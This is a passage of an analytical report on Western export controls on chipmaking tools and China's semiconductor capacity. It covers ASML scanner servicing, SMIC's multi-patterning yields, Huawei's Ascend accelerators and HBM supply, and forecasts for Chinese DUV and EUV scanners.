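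The shortage should also limit another round of stockpiling. At the rate planned for 2027, ASML will build about 70 immersion scanners in 150 days, and other customers are waiting for most of them.

Beijing denounced the American measures in July as a threat to global supply chains. Since 2022 it has argued that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry and pressures its allies to join in. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 about the rules issued that October. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its first rule on immersion scanners, China also retaliated by announcing export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

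Under its Blocking Rules of 2021, China can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. Such an order could require ASML's Chinese subsidiary to service a scanner that American law forbids it to service. In October 2025 China also announced that it would extend its own export controls to some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, though it suspended the measure a month later.

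### A scanner without parts and service

Scanners need regular servicing because their overlay drifts long before they stop working. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' fabs to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts.

The laser is a good example. In an immersion scanner it fires about 6,000 times a second. If it fires for a third of the year, that makes

6,000 × 31.5 million seconds / 3 = 63 billion pulses.

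The electrodes in a lithography laser's discharge chamber erode, so the chamber wears out after tens of billions of pulses, and a busy fab has to replace it about once a year. Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer supply the replacements. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether these suppliers could keep delivering directly to Chinese fabs. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might offer a substitute.

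Getting parts would be a bigger problem for Chinese fabs than finding engineers. Most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and live there, and many could do the same work for the fabs at a higher salary, though they would lack ASML's new software and the help of its specialists in Veldhoven. Companies outside ASML's network sell copied parts, but a lens element is much harder to copy than a valve.

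Poor calibration would hurt the most advanced chips first, because they need the most exposures. Suppose an advanced chip needs 40 critical exposures and a simple one needs 10, and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. If drifting overlay doubles the loss to 2%, the yields change as follows:

| | Yield at 1% loss per exposure | Yield at 2% | Fall in good chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 critical exposures | 90% | 82% | 10% |
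| 40 critical exposures | 67% | 45% | 33% |

Estimates of how long the scanners would last vary widely. ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect all the affected tools to be unusable within a year, though it doubts that the fabs would stop. IO+ gives 12 to 18 months before yields decline. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the bill, expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete "within a few years". None shows how it arrived at its figure.

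How long scanners last without new spare parts depends largely on whether fabs can take parts from one scanner to repair another. If a fab started with 100 scanners and 20% of the working ones stopped each year for lack of a part, 51 would be left after three years. If it dismantled one stopped scanner in four to repair the other three, it would lose only 5% a year and still have 86. This works if different parts fail in different machines, but not for parts that wear out in all of them, such as the laser chamber. A Chinese supply of a few such parts could therefore extend the life of the whole fleet by years. Fabs would also have reserves of parts if they expected the ban, and they have had since April to prepare.

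### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that China's advanced fabs depend on ASML's scanners and on constant service. ASML argues that a ban would push China to replace the scanners sooner, and Stanciuc reports that Dassen repeated this in October. Both claims can be true, since a fab that depends completely on ASML today can still get a Chinese supplier sooner because of a ban.

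An export ban can affect the lead in chips differently from the lead in chipmaking equipment. Suppose a ban on selling ASML's immersion scanners to China starts in 2027, and China makes its own in volume by 2030 instead of 2032. Chinese fabs would be short of scanners for three years. In 2030 and 2031 they would use Chinese machines instead of ASML's and be about as well off as without the ban. The American and Taiwanese lead in chips would therefore grow during the first three years and shrink little afterwards. ASML's lead over Chinese toolmakers would end two years early, and it might then face cheap competition in other countries too. Much of the benefit would go to the United States, while Europe would bear much of the loss.

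ASML's argument would count against the ban even for chips if Chinese toolmakers learned enough from immersion lithography to reach EUV sooner. This is plausible, since ASML's immersion business paid for much of its work on EUV. But reaching EUV this way takes many years, and the American government may care mostly about the next five.

It is also unclear how much a ban could speed up China's development of its own scanners. The Chinese government has treated chip equipment as a priority for years and has known since 2019 that it could lose access to foreign scanners, so more money or urgency might add little. A ban is more likely to have an effect by bringing Chinese toolmakers customers. Fabs that can buy from ASML do not want to risk their yield on unproven Chinese scanners, so Chinese toolmakers get little of the practice in real production that a ban would give them.

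Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. ASML earns a fifth of its revenue in China, and the American toolmakers want their foreign rivals to face the same restrictions they do. Evidence from the fabs would be more useful than either side's predictions, and some already exists.

Chinese spending since 2022 supports the claim that China's chipmakers depend on ASML. They would hardly have spent €27 billion with the company in three years if they had expected good domestic scanners within a year or two. The spending is weaker evidence that they depend on ASML for servicing, because a fab that planned to maintain its machines alone would buy just as many, or more.

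The American tools already in China provide a test of a servicing ban. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had to stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, and four years later those fabs are still making advanced chips, so a ban seems unlikely to cause a general shutdown within a year. However, ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, so the fabs had local replacements and expertise for much of this equipment. They have nothing comparable for lithography. A better test would compare how often the American machines were out of service with the figure for similar machines that Tokyo Electron kept maintaining, but Chinese fabs have no reason to publish that data.

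One could test ASML's claim by comparing Chinese toolmakers' market share in restricted and unrestricted equipment. If restrictions speed up substitution, their share should have risen faster in the restricted types after 2022, and by a wider margin than before. A rise across all types would point to Chinese government policy instead. Lithography allows a similar comparison, because the Dutch government restricted immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024 but not most dry scanners. If Chinese fabs began ordering domestic immersion scanners for production while still buying dry ones from ASML, that would support Dassen. Repeat orders would be the most convincing evidence, since a fab may buy one machine to please the government but will buy more only if the first one works.

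## How China makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes processors for Huawei's phones and AI accelerators on immersion DUV scanners. Its newest process packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but less densely than the 5 nm process TSMC put into production in April 2020. Reaching this density with DUV takes many extra steps, which lower yield, especially for large dies. In 2026, however, a shortage of fast memory probably limits Huawei's accelerator output more than SMIC's production does.

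### What teardowns found

According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, SMIC had published no roadmap identifying its chipmaking processes, so analysts buy Huawei's phones, cut the chips open and measure them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made with a process called N+1. In late 2023 Huawei released the Kirin 9000s, a phone processor made with the next version, N+2. In December 2025 TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a third version, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 from Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max.

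TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) describes N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class technology", while Tom's Hardware stresses that it still lags behind other chipmakers' 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) provide the most detailed public measurements in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, which compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6.

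| Process | Chip | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 2023 | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | – | 138, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | 224 |

The N+2 figure is a rough calculation from the size of its cells, and the N3P figure comes from Epoch AI.

TSMC started 7 nm production in April 2018, about four years before SMIC if SMIC's N+1 process counts as 7 nm, or five and a half years if only N+2 does. At 5 nm, TSMC's lead had passed five and a half years by late 2025, and SMIC still hadn't matched TSMC's density.

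Comparing chips by density also makes SMIC's process look better than it is. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. Some of this difference comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

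The evidence about SMIC is weaker for accelerators. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's sales in 2025 are therefore poor evidence of how many accelerators SMIC could make.

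### Ten exposures where EUV needs three

An immersion scanner can't print lines closer together than about 76 nanometres, but the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. SMIC reaches these smaller pitches with multi-patterning. For the transistor fins, Ahmad and Wagner infer that it prints lines every 128 nanometres and then doubles their number twice with spacer films, which leaves a fin every 32 nanometres. The lowest wiring layer, M0, shows signs of the same quadruple patterning. The next two layers, M1 and M2, have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, so one doubling is enough.

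Spacers leave continuous lines, which SMIC then has to cut into separate wires. Cuts less than 76 nanometres apart need separate masks. If neighbouring wires need cuts side by side, M0 takes three cutting masks (76 / 32.5 = 2.3, rounded up), and M1 and M2 take two each. A low-NA EUV scanner can print lines at a pitch of 26 nanometres, so in principle it could print each of these layers in one exposure.

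| Layer | Pitch (nm) | Immersion exposures | Rounds of spacers | EUV exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5 | 1 + 3 cuts | 2 | 1 |
| M1 | 38 | 1 + 2 cuts | 1 | 1 |
| M2 | 40 | 1 + 2 cuts | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **4** | **3** |

These exposure counts are estimates, because a teardown shows the finished wires but not the masks. SMIC may avoid some cuts by forbidding awkward layouts, and an EUV fab may need an extra exposure for the smallest cuts. The ten immersion exposures take about two minutes of scanner time per wafer at 295 wafers an hour, while the three EUV exposures take 49 seconds at 220 wafers an hour. The four rounds of spacers also need four film depositions and at least eight etching or removal steps, none of which the EUV version requires.

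SMIC got part of its density from layout instead of finer lines. It places electrical contacts directly above the transistor gates, which TSMC's N6 does not, and gives each transistor only two fins. But it is running out of such layout changes. The pitch of metal layer M1 is already 38 nanometres, the finest double patterning allows, so any finer pitch would require quadruple patterning there too. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach TSMC's 5 nm density with N+4 by applying quadruple patterning to M2 and probably M1, but they expect this to take longer than the last step and leave less room for error.

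### What extra steps do to yield

The formula *e*^(−*A* × *D*) estimates yield, the share of dies that work, from die area *A* and defect density *D*. It implies that extra defects reduce yield most for large dies. Each processor die in the Ascend 910C measures about 6.5 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is *e*^(−0.65), or 52%. With 0.3, it is *e*^(−1.95), or 14%. A wafer has room for about 83 such dies, so about 43 work at the lower defect density and 12 at the higher.

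Extra steps lower output twice. Suppose one fab needs 50% more steps than another to make the same chip, and every step takes the same time, costs the same and adds the same number of defects. With the same equipment, the first fab finishes a third fewer wafers. Its defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.15, which cuts the yield from 52% to 38%. For every 100 good dies that the second fab makes, the first makes

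100 × (1 / 1.5) × (0.38 / 0.52) = 48 (without rounding the yields),

and each costs about twice as much. In reality, steps differ greatly in how long they take and how many defects they cause.

Published yields for SMIC vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, is usable. Another of its articles uses a figure of somewhat under 50% for Huawei's Ascend dies. For a die of 6.5 square centimetres, these yields imply 0.25 and about 0.11 defects per square centimetre, respectively.

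The estimates may differ because they refer to different dies. Analysts also disagree about what counts as a good die, because one that misses its target speed, or has a few broken circuits that the designer can switch off, may still go into a cheaper product. Yields also change as a process matures, so a yield figure for SMIC is of little use without the die's area and the date.

Epoch AI shows that yield falls sharply as die area grows. If the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 1.37 square centimetres, had a yield of 70%, an 8-square-centimetre die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%. This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies. The 910C contains two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of about 4. At that defect density, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each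 wafer, so a wafer would produce enough good dies for 25 accelerators instead of seven.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. Tom's Hardware cites a projection of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, in February 2026. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

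SMIC's accounts don't show which estimate is right because they combine all its fabs. AnySilicon puts the total at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That equals about 488,000 12-inch wafers, of which 20,000 would be 4% and 60,000 would be 12%. Some of the disagreement could come from definitions. A projection of capacity may count installed equipment that isn't yet producing much, and one estimate may count 14 nm as "advanced" while another doesn't.

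Capacity appears to be tight. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Liang and Li (2026) point out in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that many Chinese designers are competing for the same wafers.

A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7 nm production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Export controls aimed only at SMIC would then achieve less. Both companies still need imported scanners and scanner parts, since Chinese toolmakers are aiming to make only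 about five DUV scanners a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two versions that use the same processor dies. The 950PR, in production since early 2026, has slower memory and is meant for processing a user's prompt, which mostly requires arithmetic. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has faster memory for training models and generating answers.

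In September Huawei moved up the release of its next generation of chips. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that the 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 is to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei promises to double computing performance with each generation.

The table compares these chips with Nvidia's best of the same year. Memory bandwidth is in terabytes per second. Peak performance is in petaflops (thousands of teraflops) of 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind that AI chips commonly use. The 960DT's bandwidth comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and most of the other figures come from Epoch AI.

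| Year | Huawei | Bandwidth | Petaflops | Nvidia | Bandwidth | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 910C | 3.2 | – | B300 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 2026 | 950DT | 4.0 | 2 | Rubin | 22 | 35 |
| 2027 | 960DT | 9.6 | 4 | Rubin | 22 | 35 |
| 2028 | 970 | 14.4 | 8 | Rubin Ultra | about 31 | about 38 |

The 950DT trails the B300 by a factor of almost seven and Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, by a factor of 17.5. If Huawei keeps its new date for the 960DT, the gap should fall to a factor of about nine in 2027. It could widen again in 2028, when Nvidia plans to release Feynman.

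Huawei's gap with Nvidia is more stable when measured in years. The 950DT is half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from late 2022, so Huawei is at least four years behind on that measure. Its bandwidth falls between that of the H100 and the H200 from mid-2024, which puts Huawei about three and a half years behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

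Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar, but the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the price before the increase, Nvidia is now ahead on both measures.

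Huawei can't get its promised gains from SMIC's process alone, since N+4 would add only about 20% to density, so it has to put more or larger dies in each package. In the longer term it plans to stack dies and split circuits between them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei says its first phone chip of this kind, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its footprint and uses 41% less power.

Stacking large dies is much harder. If 70% of dies work, about half of all two-die stacks contain two good dies, but if only 12% work, about one stack in 70 does. Testing the dies before bonding them avoids much of this loss but can't prevent bonding faults. Two hot dies are also hard to cool when stacked. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Feynman will reportedly stack dies two years earlier, on TSMC's far denser A16 process.

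### Linking more, weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 accelerators in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips.

On paper, a full Atlas 950 performs about 16,400 petaflops (8,192 chips at 2 petaflops each), as much as 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each. It fills 160 cabinets, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). But its memory bandwidth totals 33,000 terabytes per second, more than three times that of the 17 racks. The extra bandwidth is useful for serving models, where bandwidth often limits speed.

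The chips can use this only if data reaches them in time. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 accelerators can send data to one another at 0.9 terabytes per second at once, but outside the rack the speed drops to a ninth of that. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second for the Atlas 950 is only the speed at which a chip can send data into the network. The network connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Chips in different groups communicate over shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much any congestion slows the system.

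Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network of chips relatively well. They consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many small messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less, but the software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

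The network also uses a lot of power. Nvidia can use copper cables within a rack, but Huawei's clusters are so large that they need optical links, whose modules turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei says that a new type of optical part lets its Ascend 960 cluster do without 48,000 such modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts, which is enough to run 275 Nvidia accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. Using so many modules also makes the network less reliable. If each of 48,000 modules ran for an average of 100 years before failing, one would still fail every 18 hours.

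The largest clusters are still mostly plans. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full number. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 clusters of the older 910C. 董 gives this number for the 950, but that is hardly possible, because 1,000 clusters of 1,024 chips would require nearly all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

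### Why memory may be the bottleneck

HBM is difficult to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each memory die and its bond are good 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have decades of experience with memory, but American export controls have barred them from selling HBM to China since the start of 2025.

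Before the ban took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI expects this reserve to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators this year, with memory from these sources:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, including smuggled stacks | 430,000 |
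| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the accelerators use Chinese HBM. The estimate for the 950DT is generous, because it assumes 96 gigabytes of memory each. The same HBM would supply a third fewer 950DTs with the 144 gigabytes that Huawei advertises for the full version. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre, half of the year's estimated production. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI derives them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

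CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is expanding HBM production quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, may add about a tenth as much. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of this year's added output will only reach accelerators in 2027. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best. CXMT is further along in ordinary memory, where it has just begun mass production on a new generation, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

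Memory is more likely than SMIC's wafer output to limit Huawei, although Liang and Li's account suggests that SMIC could be the tighter limit. By a rough calculation, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,500 wafers a month at a yield of 35%, or 6,200 at 20%. If Huawei also needs 40 million phone chips a year, those would add nearly 11,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. The total of 14,000 to 17,000 would fit into even the low estimate of China's capacity, but it would leave very little for other Chinese designers, so wafers may well limit them. SMIC would need up to 5,000 more wafers a month if it also had to make the 910C's dies. Huawei could free up wafers by producing fewer phones, but it has no comparable reserve of HBM.

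### The gap in the best chip and the gap in output

A country whose best chip is several years behind can be much further behind in the computing power it produces. Epoch AI adds up different accelerators by converting each into the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip, 4-bit petaflops | 2 | 13.5 (B300) or 35 (Rubin) | 7 or 17.5 |
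| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 |
| Average accelerator, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 7 |
| Total output, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei's output is thus just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most about 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. These are peak figures, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap larger, although Huawei's relatively high bandwidth helps it with some workloads.

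Other Chinese companies add less computing power than their sales suggest. The market researcher IDC estimates that Huawei shipped 812,000, or 49%, of the 1.65 million accelerators that Chinese companies shipped within China in 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic computing power at 80%, because its chips are more powerful than most others. Scaling up Huawei's output by these shares gives a Chinese total for 2026 equivalent to 1.1 to 1.8 million H100s, or 5% to 8% of Nvidia's output. The lower figure, based on the share of computing power, is more plausible. Even that includes accelerators with foreign memory, which China may not be able to replace once its stockpile is gone.

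More memory would raise output without improving the best chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to about 9. Multiplying the two gives the gap in output if Huawei had only Chinese HBM:

2026: 73 × 2.7 = 197
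2028: 11 × 9 = 99

By 2028, weak processors would therefore limit Huawei almost as much as scarce memory would. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, whose memory and speed Nvidia may still change. Epoch AI also made the forecast before Huawei brought the 960DT forward. For 2030, Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, somewhat less than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

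## Who could build a rival to ASML's machines

China is making the most serious attempt to replace ASML's scanners. According to unnamed sources, a state-owned company in Shanghai has started building a handful of immersion DUV scanners a year, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has an EUV machine that produces light but no chips. ASML's history suggests that Chinese scanners will print 7 nm chips in large numbers only in the mid-2030s, and that a Chinese EUV scanner will take until the late 2030s. Both could come a few years sooner. Companies in Japan and the United States are also working on alternatives, but none is close to selling a complete EUV scanner.

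### From a light source to volume production

News reports about lithography often mix up achievements that are years apart. Chen (2025), in *Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China*, reproduces a newspaper story whose headline has Chinese scientists making 14 nm chips with a desktop-sized EUV light source. A light source alone can't print anything. Five milestones help to keep such claims apart:

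| Milestone | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Working light source | The maker can produce the right wavelength at a certain power |
| Complete prototype | Source, optics, mask and stages together print a pattern on a wafer |
| First working chip | The layers line up well enough for at least one chip to function |
| Machine in a customer's fab | A chipmaker's own engineers test it alongside other tools |
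| Volume production | It prints products in quantity, at a yield the chipmaker can accept |

Makers don't always pass these milestones in the same order, and the last step can take the longest. ASML's EUV machines took 13 years to go from the first prototypes in 2006 to products on sale.

The next table shows how far each Chinese effort has reportedly come.

| Effort | Furthest milestone | Main doubt |
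|---|---|---|
| Aishengna, immersion DUV scanner | Machine in a customer's fab | No published speed, overlay or yield |
| SMEE, dry DUV scanner for 90 nm chips | Complete prototype, perhaps production | Accounts of its sales conflict |
| Shenzhen laboratory, EUV scanner | Working light source, joined to optics | It has not exposed a wafer |
| Langdao Silex, EUV light source | Working light source | Very low power |
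| Harbin Institute of Technology, EUV light source | Working light source | Its method may not suit chip production |

### The immersion scanners of July 2026

In late July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two unnamed people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing a single source, in a story The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

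Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website. Reuters' source said Aishengna had taken over teams from two older Chinese firms, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Company records give this claim some support, because they show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

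It is unclear whether chipmakers have received the first machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) states that Aishengna has delivered five. A day earlier, Reuters reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT expected theirs later in the year. Earlier test machines may explain some of the confusion. SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng since September 2025, and James mentions unconfirmed reports that Yuliangsheng had placed three machines in fabs by the end of that year.

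Nobody outside the programme has seen figures for the new scanner's speed or overlay. The *Financial Times* compared Yuliangsheng's design with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009. The new scanner reportedly prints the layers of 28 nm chips in single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. SMIC's existing 7 nm chips don't show that it can, because SMIC made them on ASML's scanners.

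Korean experts quoted in ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect two to three years of testing and initial yields of 10% to 20%. The yield range is only a rough guess because yield depends so much on the chip, but the testing time fits SMIC's plans, which were to bring Yuliangsheng's scanner into its production lines from 2027.

Many important components still come from Japan, and James attributes the low output in 2026 to late deliveries of these parts. SMEE, by contrast, claims a domestic share of more than 90% for the key components in its own chipmaking scanners, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such a percentage is a poor measure of independence, because a scanner without a lens is useless even if all its other parts are Chinese.

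SMEE's record is a reason for caution. The company has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002 and had a 90 nm prototype in 2011. AI Futures Project says that machine has never sold commercially, but James describes the series as in mass production by May 2025. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine online, then promptly deleted the post. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that similar rumours have circulated for years. The 2026 reports are stronger because they name a company, its customers and its planned output, but they rely on at most three anonymous people.

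### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

The main evidence for a Chinese EUV scanner is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that a team in a guarded laboratory had completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the builders made the machine many times larger to get more power.

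The team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names. They salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble EUV and DUV components while a camera films each desk. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research institute, worked out how to feed the EUV light into the optical system.

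By the time of the report, the machine had produced EUV light but no working chips, so Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) calls it a light source. That label may be slightly too narrow, since the machine also has optics. But a complete prototype would have to print a pattern on a wafer, and James wrote in August 2026 that the machine still hadn't exposed one.

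The Chinese government wants working chips from this prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even then, a first working chip would be some way from volume production. The machine also depends on salvaged foreign parts, so China couldn't simply build dozens more.

### Fifteen watts of EUV light

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. Like ASML's source, it fires a laser at a target to make a plasma. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV output and 100 hours of continuous operation. These are the company's own figures, and EconoTimes, in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype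 in Shanghai* (2026), could not verify that they describe the model on display.

ASML needed 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. If everything else in the scanner were equally good, 15 watts would be enough for

125 × 15 / 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour.

Langdao converts about 1.5% of the laser's power into EUV light. At that efficiency, it would need a 40-kilowatt laser, similar in power to Trumpf's, to match the 600 watts of ASML's current sources. The source would also have to last far longer than 100 hours.

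The device may be meant for inspecting masks rather than printing chips. Langdao's product page calls it a low-power source, and fabs need weak EUV sources for that job. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, compared it with the work of a Korean firm that makes sources for inspection.

Other Chinese groups have made more progress on particular measures. A team under Lin Nan, a former ASML light-source specialist, uses solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide ones and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs about 5.5%, according to James. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts by sending an electrical discharge through the plasma. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes discharge sources as simpler and cheaper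 than ASML's, but useful mainly for inspection.

### How ASML's history gives a date

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of when Chinese scanners will enter "large-scale commercial use". To qualify, immersion DUV scanners must be able to make 7 nm chips, and EUV scanners must be able to make chips at 5 nm or better. A working light source or a few good chips from a laboratory would not count.

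Hamish Low, Joshua Turner and Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, assume that China will need as long as ASML and its customers did:

China's finish = China's start + (ASML's finish − ASML's start).

The result depends on which Chinese event is matched to which event in the history of ASML or the wider industry. The analysis therefore makes two comparisons for each technology, one between whole industries and one between particular machines, and calculates an early and a late date for each.

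| Comparison | Earlier events | Years | China's start | China's finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV industry, early | Nikon's research machine, 1988, to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018 | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV industry, late | ASML's first commercial DUV machine, 1991, to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018 | 27 | SMEE's first DUV sales, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV machines, early | ASML's scanners of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di, 2015 | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
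| DUV machines, late | ASML's scanners of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018 | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV industry, early | EUV LLC, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020 | 23 | A national industrial plan, 2015 | 2038 |
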